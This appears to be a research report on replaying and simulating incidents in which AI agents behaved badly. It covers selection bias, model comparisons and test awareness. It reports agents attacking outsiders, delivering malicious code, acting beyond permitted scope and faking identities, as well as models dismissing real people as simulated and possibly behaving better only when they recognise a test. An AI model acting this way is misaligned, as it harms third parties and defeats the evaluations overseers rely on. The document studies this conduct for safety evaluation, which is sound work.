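Investigators choose which incidents to replay because something bad happened in them, and this selection inflates the failure rate. Suppose an agent attacks in half of its runs on one task in ten, and in 1% of its runs on the others. Its overall attack rate is 5.9%. If an investigator picks a run that contains an attack and reruns that task from the beginning, the agent will attack again 43% of the time, because 85% of attacks come from the dangerous tasks. The replay rate is seven times the overall rate, even though no earlier step has affected a later one.

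As with the destructive incidents mentioned earlier, selection also distorts comparisons between models. A ranking based on one model's worst run is biased against that model. Anthropic had nine models take the next turn at the point where each of three incidents turned harmful. In each case, the model from the original incident was the least likely to hold back, or close to it. In Mythos 5's own incident, it held back 23% of the time, compared with 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. In the internal research model's incident, however, Mythos 5 held back about 38% of the time and Opus 5 almost never did.

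Replays of a selected incident can still show what would have changed its course, because every version starts from the same bad situation, but they can't show how often agents get into that situation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents of such severity. Dividing four by the total wouldn't give a useful estimate of the risk either, because most of those transcripts presumably gave the models no comparable opportunity.

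### Starting late in a simulated world

AISI's replays all begin after Mythos 5 has chosen its target and prepared the attack. None of the edited summaries removes that plan while keeping the earlier failed attempts, so the replays test the effect of new information but not the effect of the steps that led to the plan. They also don't identify a decisive step earlier in the run.

Simulations with new scenarios start closer to the beginning. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 security challenges in which the agent received a summary of failed attempts and could then attack an outsider. Anthropic built its own exercises, in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope.

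| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: took any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 often reached the final stage of an attack without inheriting one, so it did not need the replayed history to behave this way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently continued the inherited attack but almost never completed one in AISI's new scenarios. Inheriting an attack already under way may have made them more likely to pursue it, though the replay also counted mere preparation. The gap between the two columns shows how strongly the rates depend on the test. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and its simulator tried to provoke misconduct.

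A low rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model was unwilling. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios, but practical obstacles came up in its reasoning more often than harm or scope. It might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

As in the sabotage tests, recognising the simulation could make a model behave better or worse. Only 2% of AISI's new scenarios led Mythos 5 to consider that it might be in a test, but later Claude models considered this much more often, so their lower attack rates could reflect better recognition of tests rather than better conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay results.

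They nevertheless advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because in July Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated. In Anthropic's exercises, too, every run with severe harm included a claim that the environment or the people in it were fake. That claim was correct, so those runs can't show whether the model would have stopped if the claim had been false.

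Starting a replay earlier can reveal more than adding evidence at the end. Anthropic gave the internal research model a way to abandon its task without penalty at two points. The model quit within four turns every time when the option was available from the moment its assigned target went offline, but within ten turns only 40% of the time when the option came later, while it was working out whether the internet was real. Both the model's situation and its history had changed between the two points. To separate their effects, an evaluator could restore the later situation and give some copies of the model a short factual account of it in place of the model's own deliberations.
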